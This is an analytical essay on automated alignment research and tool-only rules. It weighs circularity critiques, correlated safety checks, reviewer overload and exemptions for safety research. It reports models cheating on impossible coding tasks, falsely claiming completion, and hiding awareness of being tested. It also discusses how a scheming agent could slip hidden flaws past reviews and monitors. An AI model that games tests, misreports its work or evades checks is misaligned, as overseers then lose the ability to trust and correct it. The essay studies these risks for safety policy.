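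Most of the October papers lacked the protection of a Lean proof at first. Only 127 of the solved problems had Lean proofs on release, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), and Infobae cites the repository's figure of about 42 per cent of the main results. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three papers that had no Lean proofs, because a sign error in one also invalidated the other two, which depended on it.

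A reliable check matters even more when a model fails most of the time. Suppose it had produced a confident paper for each of the 4,000 problems, and only 372 were right. A reviewer who accepted 5 per cent of the bad papers would let through about 181. Even if the reviewer also accepted every good paper, about a third of the accepted papers would be wrong. Lean reduces that error to almost nothing. Alignment researchers who receive 4,000 arguments about how to make a model honest have no comparable way to separate the good ones from the bad.

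Mathematicians can also be delighted with a 9 per cent success rate, because the failures leave them no worse off. But a laboratory that wants to deploy a particular model needs answers to that model's problems.

The largest obstacle is Buzzard's question about the statement to be proved. Nobody has a one-line definition of "this system does what its users intend", and according to Bengio and colleagues, it appears impossible to define right and wrong behaviour formally without listing every possible case. Programmers who want to prove ordinary software correct have a milder version of this problem, because someone must first specify how the program should behave. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that even verified software can do unexpected things once people use it.

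Engineers distinguish between verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which means checking whether the specification is the right one. Tool-like AI is well suited to verification. Validation requires someone to see how the system behaves in many different situations and decide whether people would want that behavior, and an AI that is only partly aligned is a poor judge of this.

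Tools can still help with validation by finding counterexamples. A researcher could write a rule for honesty and ask a model for cases in which an assistant obeys the rule but misleads its user. Recognising such a case is often easier than thinking of one. If the model finds no counterexample, though, the rule may still be wrong, and a model with the wrong idea of honesty could overlook the cases that matter.

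Some parts of alignment research can be stated precisely, such as guarantees that an agent can't get past a barrier. A tool might also prove that the training target of a Scientist AI has only one best solution. But that proof wouldn't show how close an actual neural network had come to the solution. Researchers need experiments to find that out, and Lean can't check whether someone ran an experiment properly or drew the right conclusion from it.

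### What tools could supply, task by task

The estimates below assume that a tool-only rule lets researchers ask strong general models single questions, and that people approve each experiment.

| Task | What permitted tools could supply | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and summarising papers | Nearly all of it | Read the few that matter |
| Proving theorems and checking software | Nearly all of it, once the statement is precise | Write or approve the statement |
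| Suggesting hypotheses and experiments | Plenty of suggestions | Choose the good ones |
| Predicting results | Possibly a lot, if a Scientist AI works | Test the predictions |
| Writing code for experiments | Most of it | Approve and start each run |
| Running long series of experiments | Individual runs | Approve the next run, at a large cost in speed |
| Interpreting results | Other explanations, with rough probabilities | Decide which to believe |
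| Defining good behaviour and designing tests | Drafts and counterexamples | Most of the difficult thinking |
| Assessing whether a model is safe | Proofs and checks of particular parts | Judge the whole |

The case for tools is strongest for theorems, because tools have already done work there that experts couldn't. The estimate for predicting results is the least certain, because it depends on a system that so far exists mainly as a plan.

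A tool-only rule would hinder research most in long series of experiments, which are what the autonomous agents in Anthropic's studies did best. It would hinder work on definitions and safety assessments much less, because autonomous agents haven't shown that they can do that work well.

Much of the table would change if regulators decided that a strong general model is too easy to turn into an agent. Researchers would keep literature search and narrow proof assistants, but they would lose most of the help with hypotheses, code and interpretation. They might have to wait for somebody to build a Scientist AI, whose developers would have to show that a short program couldn't turn it into an agent too.

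## Whether the results of autonomous research could be trusted

At present, nobody could show that an autonomous researcher's assessment of its successor was right. Some critics of bootstrapping also think the plan is circular, because it needs a trustworthy AI researcher before anyone has done the research that would show how to build one. Carlsmith has a good reply, but it leaves developers with a hard first step. The UK's AI Security Institute argues separately that agents and reviewers could reach a false conclusion about safety even if no agent is scheming. Much of that objection also applies to people working with permitted tools, though usually with less force.

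### The charge of circularity

Stated exactly, the charge has three premises:

1. Developers will rely on an autonomous AI researcher to work out how to make very capable AI trustworthy.
2. They can rely on its results only if the researcher is itself trustworthy.
3. Any AI good enough to do this research is so capable that nobody yet knows how to make it trustworthy.

If all three are true, developers need the results of the research before they can start it.

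Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this charge in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the charity Karnofsky criticised in 2012 under its earlier name. They think a human-level AI would fail to solve the alignment problem, just as humans have, and would admit this if it were honest. They therefore think developers would need an AI that surpasses humanity's geniuses, but argue that you "can't trust an AI like that, before you've solved the alignment problem". *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* quotes this passage and disputes it.

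In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that humans can't tell which proposed solutions to the alignment problem are right. They say that spotting a flaw in an AI's plan doesn't help much either, because the developers can't make the AI stop producing flawed plans. The developers can only keep asking for new plans until they get one too complicated for them to see what is wrong with it.

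Aguirre's objection in *Control Inversion* is related but not circular. He argues that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think too fast and too deeply for humans to control it meaningfully. But he allows that people might in theory reach a controlled superintelligence by gradually expanding the capability of formally verified systems. So he objects to taking a step without proof that the last one was safe, rather than to going step by step.

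*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) points out a smaller circular dependency within the plan. If agents produce more research than people can read, people will need an AI overseer to read it for them. The overseer has to be reliable and aligned, but building such a system is one of the goals of the research it would oversee.

### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith's first point is that an alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. This is true almost by definition, because an aligned superintelligence would count as an MVP. But the point is useful only if developers can build a weaker MVP first. In a footnote, Carlsmith says he is assuming that a weaker system would be no harder to align.

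The assumption seems reasonable, since people can follow more of what a weaker system does and it has fewer ways to cause harm. But it isn't enough to answer the charge, because a task can be easier than aligning a superintelligence and still be too hard.

His main answer concerns the order in which people do the research:

1. Humans, with help from AIs weaker than an alignment MVP, do a large amount of experimental research, which humans are fairly good at checking.
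2. Some of these experiments test methods of checking research, such as having two AIs debate a claim in front of a human judge.
3. People use the methods that work best to judge the conceptual research that they can't test directly.
4. Once they can judge both kinds well enough, they can train an AI to do both and have good reason to trust it.

Carlsmith suggests an experiment for step 2 that uses string theory, a very mathematical branch of physics. Researchers would keep some recent results out of an AI's training data. Physicists who don't know string theory would then try to reproduce those results with the AI's help, using debate or some other method. If a method often led them to the right answer, it would have helped them judge work they couldn't have judged alone.

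For subjects where nobody knows the answers, he suggests studying how an AI's behaviour carries over from easy problems to hard ones. Researchers could train it on problems of difficulty 1 and see whether it also does honest, competent work at difficulty 2. Since they can still check the answers at difficulty 2, the result is evidence about difficulty 3, where they can't check.

He recognises that the early help can't come from an alignment MVP, "on pain of circularity". He defends his hope of building an MVP without major conceptual advances by comparing it to building an AI physicist without first making great advances in physics. The comparison works for building the AI but less well for trusting it, because experiments can show that an AI physicist is wrong, while they can't settle conceptual research.

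*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives the same answer but specifies a starting point. Developers need only an agent that they can trust with machine-learning projects that would take a human expert about a year. They ask it to build an agent they can trust with two-year projects, and continue from there. A weaker agent might be able to supervise a stronger one if many copies of the weaker agent grade the work together, or if it has answers that the stronger one lacks. For example, the weaker agent could ask the stronger one to forecast past events without telling it the outcomes.

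Readers of the post objected that this assumes the solution. One wrote that Claude still cheated on programming tasks that take an hour, so an agent that people could trust for a year would be closer to a solution to alignment than a starting point. The author replied that someone does have to align an AI at some point, but that this AI needn't be much smarter than humans or do much more work than humans can evaluate.

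### What is left of the circle

Carlsmith's ordering avoids strict circularity because nothing in step 1 depends on the results of step 4. The agents in Anthropic's August study have already done some of the work described in step 1. Premise 3 of the charge is also too strong as a general claim, because an AI can do useful alignment research long before it surpasses humanity's geniuses.

However, developers still have to move from research they can check to research they can't, and the evidence for that step is always indirect. The string theory experiment works because somebody already knows the answer. Nobody knows whether a safety assessment will still hold for an AI much smarter than us, so researchers would have to assume that a method that works on string theory also works on this question. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith discusses the similar problem of learning from an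 AI's behaviour in safe situations whether it will follow instructions in dangerous ones.

He doesn't think such a gap makes knowledge impossible, since you can be confident that your friend Bob wouldn't stab you with a butcher's knife even if you've never handed him one. This is a fair point, but part of that confidence comes from knowing how other people behave around knives. Researchers have no such experience with AIs that could take over from humans, and can't safely get it.

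If an agent might be scheming, some of the circularity returns. Carlsmith compares judging research to judging an alibi. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed, consistent story partly because most people couldn't invent one like it, but a superintelligence could, so the same story from it would prove very little. Likewise, a review that reliably finds honest mistakes in an agent's code may miss a flaw that the agent has hidden on purpose. How much reviewers can trust a check therefore depends on what they already believe about the agent's motives, which is one of the things they are trying to find out.

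Carlsmith thinks there are ways around the problem of scheming. The first AIs good enough to automate alignment research might not scheme, or people might detect and prevent it. As a last resort, people could use an AI that may be scheming but accept only work they can check very thoroughly, though he says this option should scare us. It would also exclude most conceptual research, where people need the most help.

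The circularity therefore reduces to a demanding first step, in which developers need an automated researcher that is honest enough, in work they can check well enough, to improve the next round of checking. Carlsmith suggests in another footnote that much of the resistance to automated alignment research is about this step, because critics think it needs more success by human researchers than supporters are planning on. Logic can't settle that disagreement, which is about how difficult alignment is. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* argues that this uncertainty alone is enough to condemn the plan, since the companies intend to solve a problem of unknown difficulty with a technique that nobody has ever used.

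People who use permitted tools mostly avoid the problem of needing aligned researchers before alignment is solved. They don't have to align themselves, and they can trust a proof assistant's small checker without aligning it. The problem returns if they rely on a strong general model for hypotheses or summaries, because a scheming model could steer their work by leaving things out. A tool-only rule would limit what such a model could do, but it wouldn't make the model's answers honest. A researcher who distrusts the model can still ignore its advice and work more slowly, whereas the later stages of the bootstrapping plan can't proceed without the agents.

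Yudkowsky and Soares's second argument applies almost unchanged to human research. They say the field hasn't shown that it can tell good plans from bad ones, even when everyone involved is human, nobody is trying to fool anyone, and people have years to think. If so, restricting researchers to tools would make it easier to know who had written a plan, but not whether it would work.

### Failure without scheming

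In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argued that bootstrapping could fail even with agents that never scheme. They worry that developers could fail but believe they had succeeded. They set aside two other cases, one where an agent sabotages the research and one where nobody finds a solution. In the second case, the developers would at least know they had failed.

Their argument starts from "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and which humans judge badly in a systematic way. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, because it's hard to write down what makes the answer right, but people are good at it. Deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much larger one is also fuzzy, and people may be consistently wrong about it. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for example, accepted that light travels through an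 invisible substance called the aether, although they had little evidence for it.

Alignment research requires many judgement calls because researchers can't measure alignment directly. They can't put a possibly dangerous AI in charge of something important to see what it does, so they measure substitutes, such as its answers to questions designed to test honesty, and then decide how much these reveal. Physicists abandoned the aether because experiments kept contradicting it, but an alignment researcher who is too optimistic may learn of the mistake only after a company has deployed a dangerous system.

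An agent that learns from human approval will learn the humans' mistakes along with their good judgement. It will also tend to make the mistakes that reviewers don't notice, because training discourages the others. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an agent's work contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. Training then removes every kind of error they caught:

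| Round of training | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share that reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 82% |
| After one round | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| After two rounds | 0.9 | 8.1 | 18% |

The total has fallen from 100 errors to 9, so the work has improved. But the reviewers now find fewer than two, and they could easily conclude that the research is almost perfect. The example is also optimistic, because it assumes that training never creates new subtle errors. One reader of *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* recalled an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to hold a ball. The hand learned to look as if it were holding the ball, because this was easier and the human graders couldn't see the difference.

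Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model being tested could then work out the test's purpose from the file name. A reviewer who knew to check the name would spot the problem. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from clues that people don't notice, so a test could contain clues to its purpose that no reviewer would look for.

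Current models sometimes mislead people when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing one in 29 per cent of samples. Both companies have since released newer models, and the tasks were impossible by design, so these rates don't describe ordinary research. In Anthropic's August study, the monitor found cheating in only 2.4 per cent of attempts. But the real alignment problem may turn out to be more like an impossible task than a benchmark.

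These problems also affect people with tools, though to a lesser degree. Humans make systematic errors, and a scientist who wants to publish has reasons to write what reviewers will accept. But a human researcher gets a few dozen reviews in a career, while an AI can get many thousands of ratings in training. Human colleagues are also quite good at guessing what other humans get wrong.

The permitted tools have the same problem, because companies train question-answering models on human approval too. A Scientist AI might do better, since Bengio and colleagues would train it to give correct probabilities instead of to win approval. For today's general models, a tool-only rule would mainly keep errors smaller and give a human more chance to catch them. An agent can spend a weekend running 50 experiments based on a wrong interpretation. If a model suggests the same interpretation in reply to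 a question, a researcher has to accept it before any experiments follow, although they may well accept a persuasive mistake.

### Checks that fail together

A safety assessment can reach the wrong conclusion from sound evidence if the people who put it together wrongly assume that the pieces of evidence are independent. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest that the next agent isn't scheming. Together the papers look like very strong evidence, but they may all be wrong if they rely on the same mistaken theory of how language models form a personality.

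The size of the effect is easy to calculate, but Bowkis and colleagues give no miss rates, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose developers test a new model's behaviour, read its written reasoning and probe its internal activity, and that each of these three checks misses 10 per cent of dangerous models.

- If the checks are independent, all three miss a dangerous model with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.
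- If they are fully correlated, they all miss the same models, so the probability is still 10 per cent. The second and third checks add nothing.

Real checks would fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a small overlap in what they miss can greatly increase the share of dangerous models that pass all three. Suppose that each check still misses 10 per cent of dangerous models, but that 1 per cent have some trait that defeats all three checks, and that the checks are independent for the rest. About 1.1 per cent of dangerous models would then pass all three, 11 times as many as in the independent case. Adding more checks of the same kind could never bring the figure below 1 per cent.

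The ability to recognise a test is a plausible example of such a trait, because a model that knows it is being tested can behave well and write innocent-looking reasoning. Lermen reports figures from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in only about 1 per cent of transcripts, but probes of its internal activity found signs of this awareness in about 29 per cent. When researchers suppressed those signs, misaligned behaviour increased modestly. The probes detected awareness that reading the transcripts would have missed, which is a good reason to use very different kinds of check.

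What developers want to know is how likely a model is to be dangerous once it has passed. If they thought beforehand that there was a 20 per cent chance, and safe models always pass, Bayes' rule gives:

P(dangerous | passed) = 0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8)

Here m is the probability that all the checks miss a dangerous model. If the checks are independent, m is 0.001 and the chance that a model that passes them all is dangerous is about 1 in 4,000. If they are fully correlated, m is 0.1 and the chance is about 1 in 41, or 2.4 per cent. The developers would have the same three test reports in both cases.

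One way to reduce the problem is to draw a network that records which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions, and then calculate the overall probability from it. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes do this, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers could do the same. But the technique helps only with connections that somebody has noticed, and they warn that the connections could change suddenly. For instance, if a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed models couldn't do this would become doubtful at the same time.

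Existing proposals for using AI to help people judge hard questions don't solve this either. In a debate, for example, two AIs break a claim into smaller claims until a human can check one of them. This works well for a chain of deductions, where one faulty step is enough to refute the conclusion. But a safety assessment is more like a collection of partial evidence, and somebody still has to decide how much of it overlaps.

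Human researchers can also share a mistaken theory for decades, because they read the same papers and learn from the same supervisors. Automation makes this worse when thousands of researchers are copies of one model, because asking a second copy may be little better than asking the first one again. A tool-only rule would help if it kept many people with different ideas involved, but it would help less if they all consulted the same model, as many of them probably would.

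### Small risks over many generations

Bootstrapping repeats the safety assessment for every new generation, so even a small risk of a false pass adds up. If each generation has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous without anyone noticing, the chance of at least one such failure in ten generations is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

The total risk is then 18 per cent. To keep it below 1 per cent, developers would have to limit the risk at each generation to about 0.1 per cent. The 2 per cent figure is again an illustration, although it is close to the result for the three correlated checks above.

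The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same and that each generation's failure is independent of the others. Neither is likely to be exactly true:

| Risk of undetected failure at each generation | Total over ten generations |
|---|---|
| 2% for a single shared reason, so that it happens at the start or never | 2% |
| Starts at 2% and halves each time | About 4% |
| 2% every time | About 18% |
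| Starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point each time | About 49% |

Correlation between several checks on one model therefore increases the risk, but correlation between generations can reduce it. If the same method either works for all ten generations or fails immediately, the developers take the risk only once.

The rest of the table shows what Carlsmith and his critics disagree about. Carlsmith hopes each generation will help people improve their checking, so the risk falls. Bowkis and colleagues expect alignment research to become harder to supervise as agents design more elaborate experiments and capable models find more ways to misbehave, so the risk could rise. There is no data on this because nobody has yet taken a series of models through the loop and found out afterwards which assessments were wrong.

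A mistake may also do more damage in bootstrapping than in other research. If Agent 3 is dangerous and passes anyway, it helps to assess Agent 4. Its error doesn't stay at 2 per cent, because it can make every later assessment less reliable. (An early failure might also be mild enough for people to notice and correct, which would make the total lower than the formula suggests.)

Risk would accumulate in much the same way if humans with tools approved ten increasingly powerful systems one after another, because it comes from repeatedly deploying new systems, whoever did the research. But human researchers wouldn't become less trustworthy because the last system they approved was misaligned, unless they had begun to depend on it. They would also have more time between generations to discover that something had gone wrong.

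### More research than anyone could read

Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated researchers would write about 10,000 times as much as 1,000 human researchers could read. The estimate depends on a few assumptions:

- **Writing:** each agent produces about 1,000 tokens per second, around the clock. This is the speed that the chipmaker NVIDIA reported for one large model on its Blackwell chips. Together, 10,000 agents would write roughly 10¹² tokens a day.
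- **Reading:** each human reads 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week and does nothing else. A thousand people would get through 600 million words a week, or roughly 10⁸ a day.
- **Conversion:** one token counts as one word.

Lermen expects the gap to grow. If the number of agents rises with the world's AI computing capacity, and that capacity doubles every seven months, then after four years the agents would write about a million times as much as the humans could read. Even if capacity doubled every nine months, they would write about 400,000 times as much.

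Several of these assumptions make the gap look large. Agents often have to wait for experiments to finish, though Lermen expects other agents to use the computers in the meantime. Ten thousand agents is also far more than the nine that worked together in Anthropic's April study. But even 1,000 agents, each writing at a tenth of the speed, would produce about 100 times as much as the humans could read.

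A better objection is that nobody needs to read everything. Most of the tokens are working notes, and people don't read one another's thoughts before they accept a paper. At Lermen's rates, an agent writes 50 million tokens in about 14 hours. If each agent summed up every 50 million tokens in a 5,000-word paper, the 1,000 humans could just about read all the papers from the 10,000 agents, but they would have to read at full speed all week, with no time to think, check the data or ask questions.

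The main difficulty is that people would be relying on a summary one ten-thousandth as long as the work. Armstrong raised the same problem about tools in 2012. In alignment research, the summary could leave out failed runs, abandoned explanations and when an agent changed its measure of success. A monitor that reads the agents' reasoning could look for these, but Lermen warns that future models may do more of their thinking without words.

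*Control Inversion* compares the humans' position to that of a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the company's speed, so that a year at the company feels like about a week. Even if the staff were perfectly loyal, the executive would have to approve decisions based on a few short briefings, and would often hear about a problem long after someone had dealt with it.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more useful kind of summary. An agent would produce a few new research results designed to capture what can be learned from a large collection of papers, instead of choosing the most important papers from it. Researchers would score these results by whether a different agent, shown only them, could predict the original papers' conclusions. The set would be small enough for people to study carefully, but it would preserve any mistake the original papers shared.

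People may also stop checking carefully after the first few good results. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation, which found that people paid less attention as a system proved reliable. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* raises the same concern about the period when humans hand research over to AIs of roughly human ability. The work may seem to go well at first, and people could relax before it reaches the questions where mistakes matter most.

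A tool-only rule answers the objection about volume better than it answers the others, because agents can't get far ahead of people who have to approve each experiment. Volume could still be a problem, since a permitted tool can also produce more than its users can read. Mathematicians could cope with OpenAI's October papers only to the extent that Lean could check the proofs. Complacency would also remain a problem, because a researcher who has approved 200 sensible suggestions in a row is unlikely to read the next one very closely.

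*Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes testing reviewers by giving alignment experts flawed AI work, without telling them about the flaws, and counting how many they find. If the experts missed fairly simple flaws, they couldn't be expected to find difficult ones. Its author now thinks that the test mostly doesn't work in its present form, but that something similar might. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a version in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help.

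Neither proposal tests whether reviewers catch more errors in research by people using permitted tools than in research by autonomous agents, which is the comparison that matters most for a tool-only rule. Researchers could hide the same errors in both kinds of papers and give reviewers the same amount of time for each paper. They would also need to include some agents trained against human reviewers, because that training selects for errors that are hard to see, and errors planted by hand haven't gone through it. If reviewers caught many more of the errors in the human work, that would be good evidence that autonomy itself makes research less trustworthy. If they did equally badly on both, requiring human researchers would slow the work down without making its conclusions much safer to rely on.

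## How long the rule would have to last, and whether safety research could be exempt

A tool-only rule would slow alignment research. The delay matters less if every developer obeys the rule, because the research then has no deadline. If some developers escape it, those who comply lose research labour while the danger keeps growing. Governments could reduce the loss by exempting safety research, but an AI that is good at alignment research is probably also good at making AI more capable, so inspectors would need a way to find out what a company was using it for.

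### An illustrative model

Suppose, purely for illustration, that making superintelligence safe takes 10,000 expert-years of research (one expert-year is what one expert does in a year without AI) and that 500 researchers work on it. If W is the amount of work, N the number of researchers and k the factor by which AI multiplies each one's output, the time in years is

T = W / (N × k)

The factors of 4 and 100 below come from the earlier example of a 100-hour paper.

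| How the researchers work | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10,000 / 500 | 20 years |
| With tools (k = 4) | 10,000 / (500 × 4) | 5 years |
| With agents (k = 100) | 10,000 / (500 × 100) | 0.2 years, or about 10 weeks |
| Agents for half the work, tools for the rest | 5,000 / (500 × 100) + 5,000 / (500 × 4) | 2.6 years |

The mixed case is probably the most realistic of the four, since agents have so far done well mainly on problems with a measurable score. The agents' half takes about five weeks and the other half takes 2.5 years, so agents ten times as productive would save only about another month. Banning the agents delays the work by 2.4 years, half the delay it would cause if agents could do everything.

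Nobody knows the true value of any of these inputs. If the work takes 100,000 expert-years, researchers with tools need 50 years and the mixed team needs 26. The mixed team needs about eight months if agents can do 90 per cent of the work, and four and a half years if they can do only 10 per cent. The model also assumes that the agents' results are correct and that 500 people can divide the work neatly, although some discoveries have to wait for others.

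The number of researchers could also grow. About 960 people with tools could finish as quickly as the mixed team of 500. A worldwide rule would free a lot of people who now work on making AI more capable, and some of them would presumably be good at alignment research.

### Whom the rule binds

If every developer obeyed the rule, the main downside of losing the agents would be that the benefits of safe superintelligence would arrive later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure.

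A universal rule would also have to last as long as the research takes. If the rule had a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting 2.6 years would be 76 per cent, falling to 59 per cent for 5 years and 12 per cent for 20. So there would still be some reason to hurry, and restriction advocates who think the rule would be fragile should want researchers to have very good tools.

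A universal rule may not be possible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among AI developers that progress may soon have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does.

Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that this comparison can make the problem look harder than it is. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If you expect the rival to rush, you have a strong reason to rush too. But if you expect it to hold back, rushing would raise the risk from 10 per cent to 50, so you would probably hold back as well. Both sides rushing and both holding back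 can each be stable, and a treaty mainly has to convince each side that the other will comply. Carlsmith admits that this fails with a government that thinks the danger is imaginary.

Now suppose that one developer escapes the rule and will build superintelligence in three years. Researchers with tools would be 60 per cent of the way through the work by then, while the mixed team would have finished about five months earlier. If the developer needed six years, tools would be enough. If it needed only one, both teams would be too late. So in the mixed case, banning the agents changes the outcome only if the deadline falls between 2.6 and 5 years. (Finishing also does no good unless the developer who escaped the rule adopts the results.)

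The rule could push back the deadline, because developers who are behind learn from the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is about six or seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow the US. It concludes that the US could limit its companies' compute, or their use of AI in research, without necessarily losing the lead. This is a good argument for a moderate slowdown, but a tool-only rule that had to last five years would be much harder to sustain with a lead of that size.

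Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a developer who is ahead slows down to spend more time on safety. The developer gains only as much time as it is ahead. In the model, even 14 months is less than a quarter of the time that researchers with tools need, although it would be plenty if agents could do everything. A partial rule therefore takes away the agents when they would be most valuable.

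### What an exemption could look like

An exemption for safety research would have to cover building automated researchers as well as using them. If it covered only use, laboratories could use only agents that existed before the rule, such as those in Anthropic's 2026 studies. Those agents could keep reducing known faults, but bootstrapping would stop because each new generation would be another prohibited system. An exemption that also allowed new generations would permit much of what restriction advocates want to prevent.

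A government could confine the agents to a few licensed data centres with inspectors on site, which would make it harder for an agent to escape or for a company to run agents in secret. But the research is useless unless its results leave the data centres, and those results could include ways to make AI more capable.

Inspectors may also see less than they need. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, but thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies aren't fully doing so, because they have intellectual property to protect. Licensing would also leave a few organisations with much more capable AI than anyone else. One of Carlsmith's main worries about international restraint is that it concentrates power, especially if it leaves room for safety research.

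A licence could also name the research it permits. This would be easy for Anthropic's August study, because the licence could list the ten faults, the size of the target models and the benchmarks. It would be much harder for conceptual research or for finding faults that nobody knows about yet. A narrow licence also restricts the project without changing what the agents can do. Given a different benchmark, the same agents could work overnight to make a model better at coding.

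A limit on how long agents may run unattended seems simpler, but running time is a poor measure of how much work agents do. The August agents made most of their progress in the first 12 hours of a 48-hour run, so a 12-hour limit might not have reduced their progress much. But the five agents in each run could do 240 hours of work between them, which 10,000 agents could do in less than a minute and a half. A limit on total agent-hours or compute would work better, provided that a person had to review the results before the next run. If someone only had to press a button, the company could keep the agents working by restarting them twice a day.

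Permission could also widen as evidence accumulates. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes Amodei's idea of checkpoints, where a developer whose model had reached some level of capability would need evidence of particular safety properties before going further.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, sets out a more concrete scheme. Companies would have to use at least 5 per cent of their compute for safety research, a share small enough that it would do little harm even if all of it went into capabilities. If the research advanced safety without advancing capabilities too much, the government would raise the minimum to perhaps 25 per cent. An exemption from a tool-only rule could grow in the same way, but the percentages would be upper limits.

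This approach depends on someone being able to judge the evidence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, who also work at the AI Futures Project, doubt that anyone can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". An exemption that grew from 5 to 25 per cent because of bad safety assessments would be worse than one that stayed small.

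### Telling safety research from capabilities research

When Leike proposed the alignment MVP, he conceded the main difficulty, which is that a system "nearby in design space" could plausibly speed up AI progress more than alignment progress. Researchers spend their time on experimental alignment work in much the same way as on other machine-learning research, so by the time an AI can contribute significantly to alignment, it may already be automating AI research in general.

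This didn't seem to trouble Leike much, because he expected AI research to be automated anyway. If so, building the MVP wouldn't change the overall rate of progress. But that answer doesn't help someone who wants an exemption from a tool-only rule, because the rule is supposed to stop companies from automating AI research, and the exemption could let them start again.

An inspector could have classified the August study by looking at the benchmarks, because agents trying to raise a model's honesty score are doing alignment research and agents trying to raise its coding score are not. The April study is harder to classify. A better way to learn from a weak teacher might one day help people supervise superintelligence, but it could also help a company train a more capable model on problems where correct answers are scarce. The code would be the same for both purposes, so an inspector could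 not tell from reading it which one the company had in mind.

The AI Futures Project also expects regulators to find it very difficult to distinguish safety research from research that makes AI more capable, since companies know more than regulators do and most research is probably a mixture of the two. It therefore proposes making companies publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety allowance to make AI more capable would then pay for the work and share the benefit with all its competitors.

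If companies had to publish their safety experiments, they might avoid using their production code in them for fear of revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to the models they deploy. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve some redactions for this reason. Under a partial tool-only rule, developers who escaped the rule could also read the published results, which would help them if the results included a better way to train models.

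Safety research would probably make AI somewhat more capable even if no company used it as cover for capabilities work. In one AI Futures Project scenario, companies spend 70 per cent of their compute on serving customers, 25 per cent on safety and 5 per cent on capabilities. The project assumes that the safety research advances capabilities as much as spending another 5 per cent of compute on them would, which doubles the effective effort on capabilities.

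A rule without exemptions is easier to enforce. The group suggests that a government could impose a temporary pause by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers, so auditors would not have to classify any research. It also suggests letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The group would prefer to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from that rule, but would drop the exemptions if they made it too complicated or too easy to game.

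### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately across the frontier, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The letter also says society may need "the option to buy time", in a passage quoted on Reece's blog (2026).

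thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* points out that the letter's signers don't ask anyone to slow down yet. In the model, the letter therefore gains no research time by itself. But the signers want tools that would work across the whole frontier, which could make a universal rule more feasible.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues responded with a narrower plan. Governments would decide in advance when automated AI research becomes too risky. If it reached that point, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer. Automated alignment researchers would keep working, but the plan would also require the distinction that inspectors find hard to draw.

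In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlines a law under which a company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that alignment, security and safety work are exempt.

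A wait of this kind is nearly the reverse of a tool-only rule. The company can build the powerful system and use it for alignment research immediately, while its capabilities researchers must keep using the previous model. This would suit the bootstrapping plan very well, if anyone could enforce the distinction between alignment and capabilities work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as which.

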